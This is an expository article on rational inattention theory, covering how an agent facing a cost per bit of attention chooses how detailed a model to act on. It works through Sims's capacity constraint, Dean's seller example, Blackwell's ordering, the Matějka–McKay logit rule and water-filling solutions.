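# How much detail a bounded agent should model when attention is costed in bits

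## The agent, its model and information measured in bits

Rational inattention is a theory, developed mainly in economics, of how an agent, such as a person or a firm, should use its limited attention. The agent can't take in all the information available to it, so it has to act on a simplified model of its situation, and it chooses how detailed to make that model. A more detailed model leads to better decisions but takes more effort. Economists in this field mostly measure that effort in bits, the unit engineers use to measure data traffic, and then ask which model is worth most to the agent after subtracting the effort.

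The idea that attention is scarce goes back at least to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, and that these people bear most of its cost. By cost he largely meant time, and he advised friends to include their reading when working out what their newspaper cost them.

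Christopher Sims, a macroeconomist at Princeton, measured limited attention in bits in two papers of 1998 and 2003. He wanted to explain why people react to economic news slowly and erratically, which other models could reproduce only with elaborate adjustment costs. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he let actions depend on observations only through a communication channel of finite capacity, and found that this one constraint has much the same effect as an adjustment cost. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) adds the everyday observation that most people meet far more information relevant to their economic choices than they ever respond to.

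### A seller who does not know demand

In *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, Dean (2022) gives the example of a seller who must choose one of three prices before learning whether demand is good, medium or bad. These levels of demand are the states. Each state fully describes everything that the seller is uncertain about and that affects its profit. The seller's prior is the probability it assigns to each state before it learns anything. Its actions are the three prices, and its utility is the profit from each price in each state.

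| Demand | Prior | High price | Middle price | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/6 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −10 | −3 | −1 |

With only the prior, the seller expects a profit of −7/6 from the high price, 1/2 from the middle price and 1/3 from the low price, so the seller picks the middle price.

Now suppose the seller first receives a signal. An information structure, which statisticians call an experiment, lists the possible signals and the probability of each signal in each state. Dean's example has two signals, one encouraging and one discouraging. The encouraging signal always arrives when demand is good, half the time when demand is medium, and never when demand is bad.

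Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the seller's probabilities after the signal. Good demand and an encouraging signal occur together with probability 1/6, medium demand and an encouraging signal with probability 1/4, so the encouraging signal has probability 5/12 in all. Dividing through, the seller now gives good demand 2/5 and medium demand 3/5. The high price has become the best one, with an expected profit of 23/5. A discouraging signal leaves medium demand at 3/7 and bad demand at 4/7, and the best the seller can do is to charge the low price and expect a loss of 1/7. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

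(5/12)(23/5) + (7/12)(−1/7) = 11/6.

The value of the information structure is 11/6, which exceeds the uninformed 1/2 by 4/3, so a seller who cares about expected profit would pay up to 4/3 for the signal. In general, the value is the expected utility of the best action at each posterior, averaged over the signals. It depends on the actions open to the agent as much as on the signals. A seller bound by contract to the middle price would expect 1/2 with or without the signal, and should pay nothing for it.

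The definition covers much more than signals in the ordinary sense. In Dean's other example, a teacher surveys a class of twelve about a new course that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each student likes a good course with probability 2/3 and a bad one with probability 1/3. The survey is an information structure with thirteen signals, from no student liking the course to all of them. If eight students like it, the odds that it is good are 16 to 1; if six do, the teacher has learned nothing about its quality.

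### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

To put a number on how much a signal tells the agent, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Claude Shannon's is entropy: for states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

in bits. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. A signal that rules out two of the four leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and so carries 1 bit. With natural logarithms in place of base 2 the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

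Mutual information generalises the subtraction to signals that rule nothing out for certain. It is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors. The seller starts with 1.46 bits of uncertainty, a little under the 1.58 bits of three equally likely states. An encouraging signal leaves 0.97 bits and a discouraging one 0.99, or 0.98 on average, so the information structure carries 0.48 bits. A single surprising signal can leave an agent less sure than it was before, but expected entropy never rises. The measure is also symmetric, so observing the signal reduces uncertainty about demand by as much, on average, as observing demand would reduce uncertainty about the signal.

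QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives figures for the simplest noisy case, in which there are two equally likely states and a signal names the true one with a fixed probability. A signal that is right 80% of the time carries 0.193 nats, or 0.278 bits. One that is right 60% of the time carries 0.020 nats, about a tenth as much.

In Sims's account of Shannon's theory, a channel consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs and the probability of each output given each input. Its capacity is the most mutual information, per use or per second, that any probability distribution over the inputs can achieve. The 80% signal can be treated as a channel with two inputs. Its capacity is 0.278 bits per use, reached when the two inputs are equally likely. If one state had a prior probability of 90%, the same signal would carry only about 0.10 bits, because the agent would already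 be fairly sure of the state. The capacity would still be 0.278 bits, since it does not depend on the prior.

Shannon proved that one can send any kind of message, whether music or a spreadsheet, through any kind of channel at a rate as close to capacity as one likes. Sims builds on this result to argue that if an agent is a channel, then to a good approximation its capacity is the only limit on how it can tie its actions to the world, and the physical details of eyes, brains or office procedures don't matter. An agent with finite capacity cannot observe a continuous quantity exactly, because an endless string of decimals can carry an infinite amount of information. Sims faults several models in finance and macroeconomics on this ground, because the agents in them have limited attention for some news but observe market prices without error.

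### Sharp categories and noisy signals

In the simplest setting, an agent's model is the representation of the state that it acts on, and its information structure limits what that representation can include. The agent cannot distinguish two states that produce the same signals with the same probabilities. Granularity is how finely the model distinguishes states: which variables it tracks, how precisely it tracks them, and which states it merges. For example, a seller whose demand depends on the weather and a rival's price might track only the price, or track both but record the temperature only as warm or cold.

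Some models partition the states into groups, and the signal reveals only which group the state is in, without error. In other models, the same state sometimes produces one signal and sometimes another, as medium demand does in Dean's example. Dean's seller could use any of the following models, and their bits and values follow from the table of profits.

| What the seller learns | Bits | Expected profit |
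|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dean's noisy signal | 0.48 | 11/6 |
| Whether demand is good | 0.65 | 11/6 |
| Whether demand is bad | 0.92 | 11/6 |
| Whether demand is medium | 1.00 | 5/6 |
| The exact state | 1.46 | 7/3 |

Three of these models are worth exactly the same but take very different amounts of information. They are worth the same because the high and low prices both earn 1 in the row for medium demand. A seller choosing between these prices needs to tell good demand from bad, but loses nothing if medium demand is grouped with either. Both partitions use bits to place medium demand firmly in one group. The noisy signal assigns it by coin toss, which takes fewer bits. Learning whether demand is medium takes more bits than any of the three and is worth much less, because it leaves good and bad demand, the two that are worst to confuse, in the same group.

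A theory that allowed only partitions would exclude the one of these models that uses the fewest bits. Dean lists one such theory, by Ellis (2012), among the alternatives to Shannon's measure. In its purest form, rational inattention does not restrict the information structure. In their review *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) see this freedom as what distinguishes it from other models of costly information, in which the modeller decides beforehand what kind of signal the agent can get. Their example is also a manager setting a price. She may track weak demand closely and strong demand loosely, so that her pricing errors are small where they would do the most harm. In every case, the agent chooses an information structure, receives a signal, updates by Bayes' rule and acts.

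### When one signal is better for everyone

The table ranks models for one seller with one set of prices. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) compared experiments across all decision problems. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent can achieve with the first any results it can achieve with the second. His work followed earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

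It is impractical to check every decision problem, but one test for comparing two experiments doesn't require checking any. If someone who sees only the first experiment's signal can produce the second's by adding noise, without knowing the state, then the second experiment is a garbling of the first. It cannot be worth more, because anyone with the first could produce the garbled signal and act on that. QuantEcon gives an example with two states. The first experiment has three signals, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The middle signal is useless because it is equally likely in both states. Replacing it with a coin toss between the outer two gives a second experiment with two signals, each right 75% of the time. Adding noise to the second experiment cannot reproduce the first. With equal priors, an outer signal of the first experiment takes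 the agent to a probability of 6/7 for one state, while no garbling of the 75% signals can take it above 3/4.

Blackwell proved in 1951 that an experiment is more informative than any garbling of it. He proved the converse only for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that the two comparisons agree, even with infinitely many outcomes. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, sets out another equivalent condition, perhaps the easiest to picture: the better experiment spreads the agent's posteriors further while their average stays at the prior.

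Garbling never adds bits, so a signal that is better in Blackwell's sense carries at least as much mutual information. But a signal can carry more mutual information without being better in Blackwell's sense. For the seller, learning whether demand is good takes 0.65 bits and the noisy signal takes 0.48, yet neither is a garbling of the other. If the seller bets on whether demand is bad, it wins three times in four with the noisy signal. Knowing only whether demand is good, it wins two times in three, the same as with no information. If the bet is on whether demand is good, the seller wins every time by learning the answer, while the noisy signal adds nothing to the 5/6 it gets by always answering no.

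Blackwell's order therefore leaves many pairs of models unranked, and an agent that has to choose between them must look at its own payoffs. Every pair can be ranked in bits, but this ranking measures only how much the agent processes, not how useful the model is, so the theory needs both a utility function and a measure of information. Researchers disagree about whether Shannon's measure is the right one for attention.

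### Which costs come in bits

Sims's own models concern information that is freely available to the agent but goes unused because the agent cannot process it all. In his account, the agent divides a single stock of processing capacity among everything it is uncertain about, so the cost of a bit is the value that capacity would have had in other uses. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), a paper on discrete choices under the same hypothesis, similarly describes the cost per unit of information as the value of a manager's attention in other tasks.

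People and firms also pay for subscriptions, telephone lines and internet connections that bring in information from outside, which Sims calls wiring. For a financial firm trading in many markets at once, wiring may cost as much as the human processing that follows, but for most individuals it is cheap by comparison. A bit of wiring and a bit of human processing have different prices, and one cannot replace the other, since a cable cannot turn news about income into a decision about spending. Sims still thinks bits are a reasonable unit for both, because the cost of each rises smoothly, perhaps in proportion, with the number of bits.

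Costly investigation is different. Sims imagines the head of a drug company who might approve a clinical trial, commission a focus group on two packaging designs, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each question starts at even odds, each answer carries exactly one bit. But the trial costs far more than the glance at the sky, so treating them as equal uses of one capacity would not help anyone decide which to undertake. The trial is expensive because nobody yet has the answer. Similarly, the teacher's survey is a valid information structure, but its cost comes from running it, and the number of bits in the result is a poor guide to that cost.

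Sims criticizes finance papers that assign investors a cost for each bit by which they reduce their uncertainty about returns. He argues that professional traders are mostly uncertain about things they could not learn from any freely available source. Small investors do neglect free information, but however hard they concentrated, they could not become nearly certain at a constant cost per bit. A cost per bit suits an agent that can look facts up much better than one that must go out and discover them.

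## A price per bit or a fixed capacity

An agent that pays for each bit has to weigh better decisions against the cost of the information behind them. Let x be the state, g(x) its prior probability, y the action and U(y, x) the payoff from action y in state x. The agent chooses P(y | x), the probability of each action in each state, to maximise

Σ g(x) P(y | x) U(y, x) − λ I(y; x),

where the sum runs over all actions and states. The first term is expected utility. In the second, I(y; x) is the mutual information between action and state, and λ is the attention price, the payoff the agent gives up for each unit of information. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets λ vary with the situation, since clearly organised information takes less effort to use.

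By choosing P(y | x), the agent in effect chooses the joint distribution of action and state, P(y | x)g(x). It can choose any joint distribution in which the states keep their prior probabilities. For example, attention can change the price a seller charges when demand is bad, but not the probability that demand is bad.

The problem can be stated without signals. Matějka and McKay (2015) prove in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that no two distinct signals lead to the same action under an optimal plan. An agent that distinguished two signals but took the same action after both would have used attention on a distinction that didn't affect its choice. Each signal therefore amounts to a recommendation, such as "charge the high price", and the signals carry exactly as much information about the state as the actions do.

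### The ceiling and its shadow price

Sims's own models use a ceiling where this problem has a price. The agent maximises expected utility alone, subject to

I(y; x) ≤ κ,

where κ is its capacity limit. In Sims's example from 2006, a saver who is unsure of her wealth decides how much to consume now and leaves the rest for later. With logarithmic utility and full information, she would consume half. Under a ceiling, her wealth is on average more than twice what she consumes, so limited attention works like a motive for precautionary saving.

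To connect the two versions, let V(κ) be the highest expected utility the agent can reach using at most κ bits of information. V never falls as κ rises. Its slope never increases, because the agent can average the action probabilities of any two plans, and the resulting plan has the average of their expected utilities and uses at most the average of their information.

The slope of V is the shadow price of capacity, meaning the extra utility per unit of additional capacity. An agent that faces a price λ processes information until the slope falls to λ. The same behaviour would be optimal for an agent whose ceiling equals that amount of information. Conversely, an agent with a binding ceiling acts as if it were paying the shadow price for each unit. A ceiling higher than the agent could ever use has a shadow price of zero. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) describes the ceiling as a second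 budget, which binds a consumer alongside wealth and has its own price.

An agent with a price per bit and an agent with a fixed capacity follow the same rule for choosing actions. In that rule, λ is the actual price for the first agent and the shadow price of capacity for the second. An observer therefore cannot tell the two apart from a single decision problem.

### The logit rule

The rule comes from the first-order condition of the priced problem. Written out with natural logarithms, mutual information is

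I(y; x) = Σ g(x) P(y | x) ln [P(y | x) / P(y)],

where P(y) is the overall probability of action y, averaged over the states. In each state the action probabilities must add up to one, and ρ(x) is the Lagrange multiplier on that requirement. Differentiating with respect to P(y | x) and dividing by g(x) gives

U(y, x) − λ [ln P(y | x) + 1 − ln P(y) − 1] − ρ(x) = 0.

The second 1 appears because raising P(y | x) also raises P(y), and it cancels the first. What remains is

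U(y, x) − λ ln [P(y | x) / P(y)] = ρ(x).

The right-hand side is the same for every action. So in a given state, all the actions the agent uses are worth the same to it, once it has subtracted the cost of taking each one more often in that state than it does overall. Solving for P(y | x), and choosing ρ(x) so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

P(y | x) = P(y) e^(U(y, x)/λ) / Σ P(z) e^(U(z, x)/λ),

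with the sum over all actions z. This is the result of Matějka and McKay. The agent chooses at random, and better actions are more likely. As λ falls towards zero, it takes the best action in every state. When λ is very high, it ignores the state and takes the action that looks best under the prior.

If the prior doesn't distinguish between the actions, the weights P(y) are equal and cancel out. The formula is then the multinomial logit, which economists use to model consumer demand and voting. They usually justify it by supposing that people misjudge each option by a random amount with an extreme-value distribution. Matějka and McKay note that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for the errors to have that distribution. In their derivation, choices are random because the agent limits its attention, and it makes most of its mistakes when the wrong choice is only slightly worse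 than the right one. In an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, an employer rarely turns down an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, but often gets marginal applicants wrong.

When the prior does distinguish between actions, the weights matter, and the rule departs from the ordinary logit. Gérard Debreu pointed out the standard problem with the logit in 1960. Suppose a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The ordinary logit gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the train's share falls even though the traveller has gained no meaningfully different option. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the two buses are equally fast has no reason to tell them apart, so the train keeps its probability of 1/2 and the buses share the rest.

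### Guessing one of two states

The smallest example has two equally likely states and two actions. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The attention price is 0.5 per nat, or about 0.35 per bit. By symmetry both weights are 1/2, so the probability of a correct match is

e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88.

That accuracy takes 0.33 nats (0.47 bits) of information and costs about 0.16. The net value is about 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing blindly. The table shows how the net value changes with more or less attention.

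| Accuracy | Information (nats) | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.704 |
| 88% | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 0.247 | 0.703 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

Going from 95% to 100% accuracy takes about as much information as going from blind guessing to 80%. The curve is also quite flat near its top, so an agent that moderately misjudged its best level of attention would lose little.

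Now suppose the first state has a prior probability of 0.7. The agent's weights shift to 0.76 and 0.24. It is right 96% of the time when the first state is true and 70% of the time when the second is, which is still 88% overall. With a prior above 0.88, it would always name the first state and process nothing, because it would already be more confident than it would choose to become at this price per bit.

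### How to find the weights

The logit rule is not yet a full solution, because the weights on the right-hand side are averages of the probabilities on the left. Matějka and McKay substitute the rule back into the agent's objective, which becomes

λ Σ g(x) ln [Σ P(y) e^(U(y, x)/λ)].

This leaves only the weights to choose, one number for each action however many states there are. The optimal weights satisfy a simple condition. For each action y, take the average over states of

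e^(U(y, x)/λ) / Σ P(z) e^(U(z, x)/λ).

The average must equal 1 for every action the agent uses and must not exceed 1 for any action it never uses. Dean (2022) points out in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* that always taking the same action satisfies the first requirement, whatever that action is, so the first requirement alone cannot show whether the agent would do better by using other actions.

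In practice, people find the weights by repetition. They start with any positive weights, use the logit rule to compute the action probabilities in each state, average these over the prior to get new weights, and repeat until the weights settle. Each round multiplies an action's weight by the average defined above, so actions with an average above 1 gain weight and those with an average below 1 lose it. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives the procedure as a pair of alternating equations. According to *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019), it is known as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, after the two engineers who independently developed it to compute channel capacity.

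For Dean's seller with three prices, suppose the attention price is 2.5 units of profit per nat, or about 1.73 per bit. The procedure starts with a weight of 1/3 on each price. The first round changes the weights to 0.30 on the high price, 0.32 on the middle one and 0.37 on the low one. Over many rounds, the weight on the middle price shrinks towards zero, and the other two settle at 0.32 and 0.68.

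| Demand | Chance of the high price |
|---|---|
| Good | 95% |
| Medium | 32% |
| Bad | 1% |

This plan uses 0.37 bits and earns an expected profit of 1.71, or 1.07 after the cost of attention. Dean's own noisy signal earns more before costs, 1.83, but it uses 0.48 bits, which leaves only 1.00 after them. When demand is medium, the high and low prices earn the same. Under this plan, the seller then charges the high price exactly as often as it does overall, which uses no information, whereas Dean's signal is a fair coin toss in that case and uses a little information.

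One can also treat the problem as a form of optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, such as piles of sand into holes. Here the agent matches states to actions. The prior fixes how much probability each state has, the weights fix how much each action receives, and the mutual information is a penalty on matching them too exactly. For given weights this is a standard regularised transport problem, and the agent also optimises over the weights. In this form the logit rule and the condition on the weights extend to arbitrary sets of actions, including continuous ones. In that condition, the logarithm of an action's average measures what the agent would gain by shifting probability towards that action, so at the optimum the agent has nothing to gain by shifting towards any action, used or unused.

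### When the stakes rise

A price per bit and a fixed capacity lead to different behaviour when the decision problem changes. Suppose all payoffs rise tenfold, so that the agent guessing between two states earns 10 for a match. With the price λ still at 0.5 per nat, the agent now guesses wrong only about twice in a billion tries, and processes almost the full bit needed to identify the state. Matějka and McKay observe that multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect on behaviour as dividing λ by that factor.

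If every payoff is multiplied by ten, an agent limited to 0.33 nats is still right 88% of the time. It was already using all its capacity in the best way, and scaling the payoffs doesn't change which way is best. Only the shadow price of capacity changes, from 0.5 to 5.

In an experiment reported in Dean's *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (2022), 52 subjects each judged whether a screen showed 49 or 51 red balls, with no time limit. A correct answer raised the chance of winning a prize by 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points. Average accuracy rose from about two thirds at the lowest stake to about three quarters at the highest. A fixed capacity for this task predicts no rise, while a constant price per bit predicts a much larger one, since anyone who was right two times in three for 5 points should be wrong only about once in 500,000 tries for 95. When Dean tested the constant price person by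 person, 44% responded significantly less to the stakes than it predicted and 19% significantly more.

An intermediate case, in which the cost per unit rises with the amount the agent has already processed, would fit many of the slower subjects better. Matějka and McKay show that the logit rule still holds if one replaces λ with the cost of one more unit at the agent's chosen level of attention.

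The experiment is also weaker evidence about Sims's ceiling than it may seem. The ceiling applies to a person's total capacity, and counting red balls uses only a tiny part of it. When the prize for counting rises, she can shift attention from other things while the shadow price of her capacity hardly changes, so in that task she acts almost like an agent with a constant price. But if the payoff from everything she attends to rose tenfold, her behaviour would not change. A constant price per bit therefore suits a model of a small task, while a fixed capacity suits a model of everything competing for the same attention.

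### The same problem in engineering

Engineers studied this problem before economists did, when they asked how far they could compress data without distorting it too much. For the agent, the distortion of an action is the payoff lost compared with the best action in that state. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the least mutual information between state and action that keeps expected distortion at or below D.

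This reverses the capped problem. Minimising expected distortion is the same as maximising expected utility, because the prior is fixed and the best achievable payoff in each state doesn't depend on what the agent does. The capped agent minimises distortion using at most κ units of information, while R(D) is the least information needed to keep expected distortion at or below D. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) notes that R(D) and the capped agent's minimum distortion, as a function of κ, are inverses. The attention price λ appears in the slope of the R(D) curve, as *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) explains. With distortion on the horizontal axis, the slope at the agent's chosen point is −1/λ.

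In the two-state example, distortion is just the probability of a wrong guess, and for D up to 1/2

R(D) = ln 2 + D ln D + (1 − D) ln (1 − D).

An error rate of 0.12 gives 0.33 nats, as before. The slope there is −2, which corresponds to the price of 0.5.

Shannon's theorem about this function gives a fraction of a bit a practical meaning. In Dean's statement of it, someone observes a long run of states and may send a single message about the whole run. R(D) is the lowest number of bits per state that can keep average distortion at D as the run grows longer. An allowance of 0.47 bits is too small for a yes-or-no question about a single state, but a run of 1,000 states gets about 473 bits in total. One could use them to identify 473 states exactly and guess the rest, and be right about 74% of the time. A code that spreads the bits over the whole run can get close to 88%. The theorem supports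 the use of mutual information most directly where similar decisions recur, and Maćkowiak and colleagues likewise expect rational inattention to describe repeated decisions best.

The overlap extends to the solution. According to Matějka and McKay, Shannon derived the logit formula in 1959 for the case of interchangeable actions, while working out how fast a channel such as a telegraph wire can carry messages within a given level of distortion. Denti, Marinacci and Montrucchio translate more of the engineers' methods into economic terms in *Rational Inattention and Rate Distortion Theory* (2018).

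The equivalence between a price per bit and a fixed capacity holds for a single decision. *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015) shows that it needs adjusting when an agent acts repeatedly in a changing environment. Each action then affects both the present payoff and the agent's later uncertainty, so the immediate loss is no longer the right measure of distortion.

### Tracking one continuous variable

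Economists most often apply the theory to a quantity that varies continuously. Maćkowiak and colleagues work through the case of a manager who sets a price y while unsure of a cost shock x. Her payoff is

U(y, x) = −r(ax − y)².

Her ideal price is ax, where x is the shock and a measures how strongly the price responds to it. The parameter r measures how much a pricing error of a given size costs her. Prices and costs are log deviations from their usual levels. Her prior for x is normal with mean zero and variance σ².

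With this payoff, the exponential term in the logit rule has the shape of a normal distribution. If the weights on the manager's prices are also normal, then her price and the shock are jointly normal, and the resulting weights are normal again. A normal distribution with the right variance is therefore the unique solution. The manager acts as though she saw the shock plus normally distributed noise.

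All that is left to choose is how much uncertainty to keep. Let v be the variance of x that remains after she has paid attention. Her best price is a times her updated estimate of x, which leaves an expected loss of ra²v. The entropy of a normal variable depends only on its variance, so the reduction from σ² to v takes ½ ln (σ²/v) nats. Define attention as ξ = 1 − v/σ², the share of the variance she removes. She then maximises

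−ra²σ²(1 − ξ) + (λ/2) ln (1 − ξ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − ξ = λ/(2ra²σ²). Since attention can't be negative, the solution is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²)).

On average, the price moves by aξ for each unit of the shock, so the manager under-reacts whenever λ is above zero. She ignores the shock once λ reaches 2ra²σ². The agent guessing between two equally likely states, by contrast, attends at least a little at any finite λ.

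Suppose r = 1, a = 1, σ² = 4 and λ = 2. Attention is then 0.75, which takes exactly one bit. If the ideal price responded twice as strongly to the shock, with a = 2, attention would rise to about 0.94. The actual response would rise from 0.75 to about 1.88, two and a half times as much. Firms' actual responses to different shocks therefore differ more than their ideal responses do.

An agent that faces a constant price for attention attends more closely when the world becomes more volatile. Its remaining variance v is λ/(2ra²), which is 1 in this example however large σ² is. If σ² doubles to 8, its attention rises to 0.875 and takes 1.5 bits. An agent with a fixed capacity of κ nats always removes the same share of the variance, 1 − e^(−2κ). With one bit, that share is three quarters, so doubling σ² leaves its attention at 0.75 and doubles the remaining variance.

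Luo and Young (2014), in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, model consumers who observe their own lifetime resources imperfectly and initially give new information a weight of 0.79 when updating their estimates. A stabilisation policy then halves the variance of the shocks to those resources. Consumers with a fixed capacity keep the weight at 0.79. If they face a constant price per unit of information, the smaller variance makes attention less worthwhile, and the weight drops to 0.68. If they cannot choose how much attention to give and receive signals with a fixed amount of noise, it drops to 0.74. A forecast of the policy's effect on consumption therefore depends on which limit the economist assumes.

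These formulas require a quadratic payoff. Sims criticises several papers for assuming normally distributed uncertainty when it is not optimal for the agent's objective. Even with quadratic payoffs, the simple formula covers only one variable, and an agent that tracks several must also decide how to divide its attention among them.

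## How much detail the optimal model keeps

A rationally inattentive agent chooses how its actions will depend on the state, and its model's level of detail follows from that choice. The payoffs, the prior and the penalty per bit of attention determine which states it merges, which variables it ignores and which options it never considers.

### Distinctions that change no action

Matějka and McKay proved that under an optimal plan, no two signals lead to the same action, because merging them would save information without lowering the payoff. An agent with three actions therefore needs at most three posteriors, however many states there are.

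Under the logit rule, the relative probability of two actions in a state depends only on their weights and the difference between their payoffs in that state. If fine weather adds 5 to the seller's profit at every price, the seller acts the same in fine and bad weather and uses no attention to tell them apart. If the weather even slightly changes the difference in profit between two prices the seller uses, the action probabilities shift slightly too. So an agent merges two states completely only when the payoff differences among the actions it uses are the same in both.

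A new option can make an agent refine its model. In an example from Matějka and McKay, one option pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and another pays 1/2 in both. If the first state has probability 0.8 and attention costs 0.5 per nat, the agent always takes the safe 1/2 and never distinguishes the states. If we add a third option that pays 5 in the first state and loses 5 in the second, the agent learns the state almost perfectly. It takes the new option in the first state and the option that pays 1 in the second, though it never used that option before. In an ordinary logit model, adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

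Prior knowledge can also make a distinction worthless. The traveller in the red bus and blue bus example treats the buses as one option because they are equally fast in every state. Matějka and McKay then let the buses differ. Each is fast (a payoff of 1) or slow (0) with equal probability, while the train's payoff is always 1/2. Suppose attention costs 0.4 per nat. If the buses' speeds are independent, the traveller takes the train about 15% of the time, although it is the best option 25% of the time. Once the correlation between the speeds falls below about −0.31, the traveller puts all their attention into finding the faster bus and never takes the train, even though the chance that both buses are slow can still be as high as 17%.

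*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) agrees that an optimal plan acquires no information that changes neither the choice nor its payoff, but disputes how the standard theory counts the rest. A recommendation such as "take the one on the left" may contain few bits, yet reaching it may require learning a good deal about the options as well as the state. The paper counts the effort of finding out which option has the useful characteristic separately. If it is right, the number of bits in the action understates the effort needed to choose it.

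### Which variables the agent ignores

Suppose a manager sets two prices, each of which should match its own cost shock. Her loss is the sum of the two squared errors. The shocks are independent and normal, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and attention costs 1 per nat.

Reducing the remaining variance v of either shock by a small amount reduces the manager's expected loss by the same amount. The attention required costs 1/(2v) per unit of variance removed. This cost rises as v falls because information depends on the logarithm of a ratio of variances. For the first shock, the cost starts at 0.125 per unit, and the manager keeps learning until it reaches 1, at v = 0.5. Reducing v from 4 to 0.5 takes ½ log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits. For the second shock, the cost starts at 2 per unit, which exceeds the gain of 1, so she ignores it.

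In general, let wᵢ be the loss per unit of variance in variable i, which was ra² for the single price in the previous section. When the variables are independent and their losses add up, the remaining variance of each is

vᵢ = min(σᵢ², λ/(2wᵢ)).

The agent ignores a variable when its stakes times its variance, wᵢσᵢ², is no more than λ/2. Engineers call this rule reverse water-filling. If each variable is a column of height wᵢσᵢ² standing in water of depth λ/2, the agent removes the part above the water and leaves the rest. The minimum in the formula prevents the agent from choosing more uncertainty than it began with. Without it, the manager would choose a variance of 0.5 for the second shock. Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, calls this restriction the no-forgetting constraint and uses it to derive the full solution.

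With a fixed capacity, the water level adjusts until the agent has used all its bits. For the same two shocks:

| Capacity (bits) | Remaining variance, first shock | Remaining variance, second shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The first two bits all go to the first shock. After that, the manager divides each extra bit equally.

A price on attention and a ceiling on it give different answers when one variable becomes more volatile. Suppose the second shock's variance rises to 4. A manager who faces a price of 1 per nat now uses 3 bits to reduce the remaining variance of each shock to 0.5, so she tracks the first shock as closely as before. A manager limited to 1.5 bits splits them evenly, which leaves each shock with a remaining variance of about 1.41. She now tracks the first shock less closely, though nothing about it has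 changed. Maćkowiak and colleagues' review describes Mondria and Quintana-Domeque's model of financial contagion, which depends on this effect. When one market becomes volatile, investors with a fixed capacity shift attention to it from a healthy market, where uncertainty rises and prices fall.

The review also describes a model by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt that applies the rule to individual firms. The model matches the large price changes that firms make only if conditions specific to each firm are about ten times as volatile as the economy as a whole. Firms then give almost all their attention to their own conditions, so their prices respond quickly to their own costs and slowly to monetary policy, as they do in the data.

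### One index in place of many variables

Whether the agent ignores a variable depends on the task as well as on the variable. Suppose the manager faces the same two shocks but sets only one price, which should match their sum. She then needs to know only the sum, which has a variance of 4.25. Her best signal is the sum plus noise, which takes 1.54 bits and reduces her uncertainty about the sum to a variance of 0.5. Her price responds equally to both shocks, including the one she ignored when she had two prices to set. If she could only get separate signals about each shock, she would again ignore the smaller one, and her expected loss would be 0.75.

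After she receives a signal about the sum of the two shocks, her remaining errors about them are negatively correlated. If she has overestimated one, she has probably underestimated the other, so the errors largely cancel for her purposes.

Fulton shows how to find such indices in general. Let W be the matrix of losses from errors in the variables, and write the variables' prior covariance matrix as LLᵀ. The eigenvectors of LᵀWL identify combinations of the variables that are independent under the prior and whose errors add separately to the loss. The eigenvalues take the place of the column heights, and the agent tracks only the combinations whose eigenvalue exceeds λ/2. The number of tracked combinations is at most the rank of W, which is the number of separate quantities that the agent's best actions depend on. For example, an agent that sets one price based on a hundred variables needs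 only one index.

With two interacting decisions, the indices are less obvious. The review gives a seller of two products the payoff

−(x₁ − y₁)² − (x₂ − y₂)² − b y₁y₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are shocks and y₁ and y₂ are prices. The indices are the sum of the shocks and their difference. If b is positive, mistakes about the difference cost more. Take b = 1, independent shocks of variance 1 and an attention price of 2 per nat. The column heights are then 2/3 for the sum and 2 for the difference, and the water level is 1. The seller spends half a bit on the difference and ignores the sum, so the two prices always move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

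Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, use the same mechanism to explain why people keep mental budgets. Someone choosing among close substitutes, such as different kinds of entertainment, gains most from working out which is currently the better buy, and may keep total spending on them fixed. For complements, it is more useful to think about the total than the mix. In *An Attention-Based Theory of Mental Accounting* (2018), an earlier version of the theory, the consumer may choose a fixed mix of complementary goods without thinking about it.

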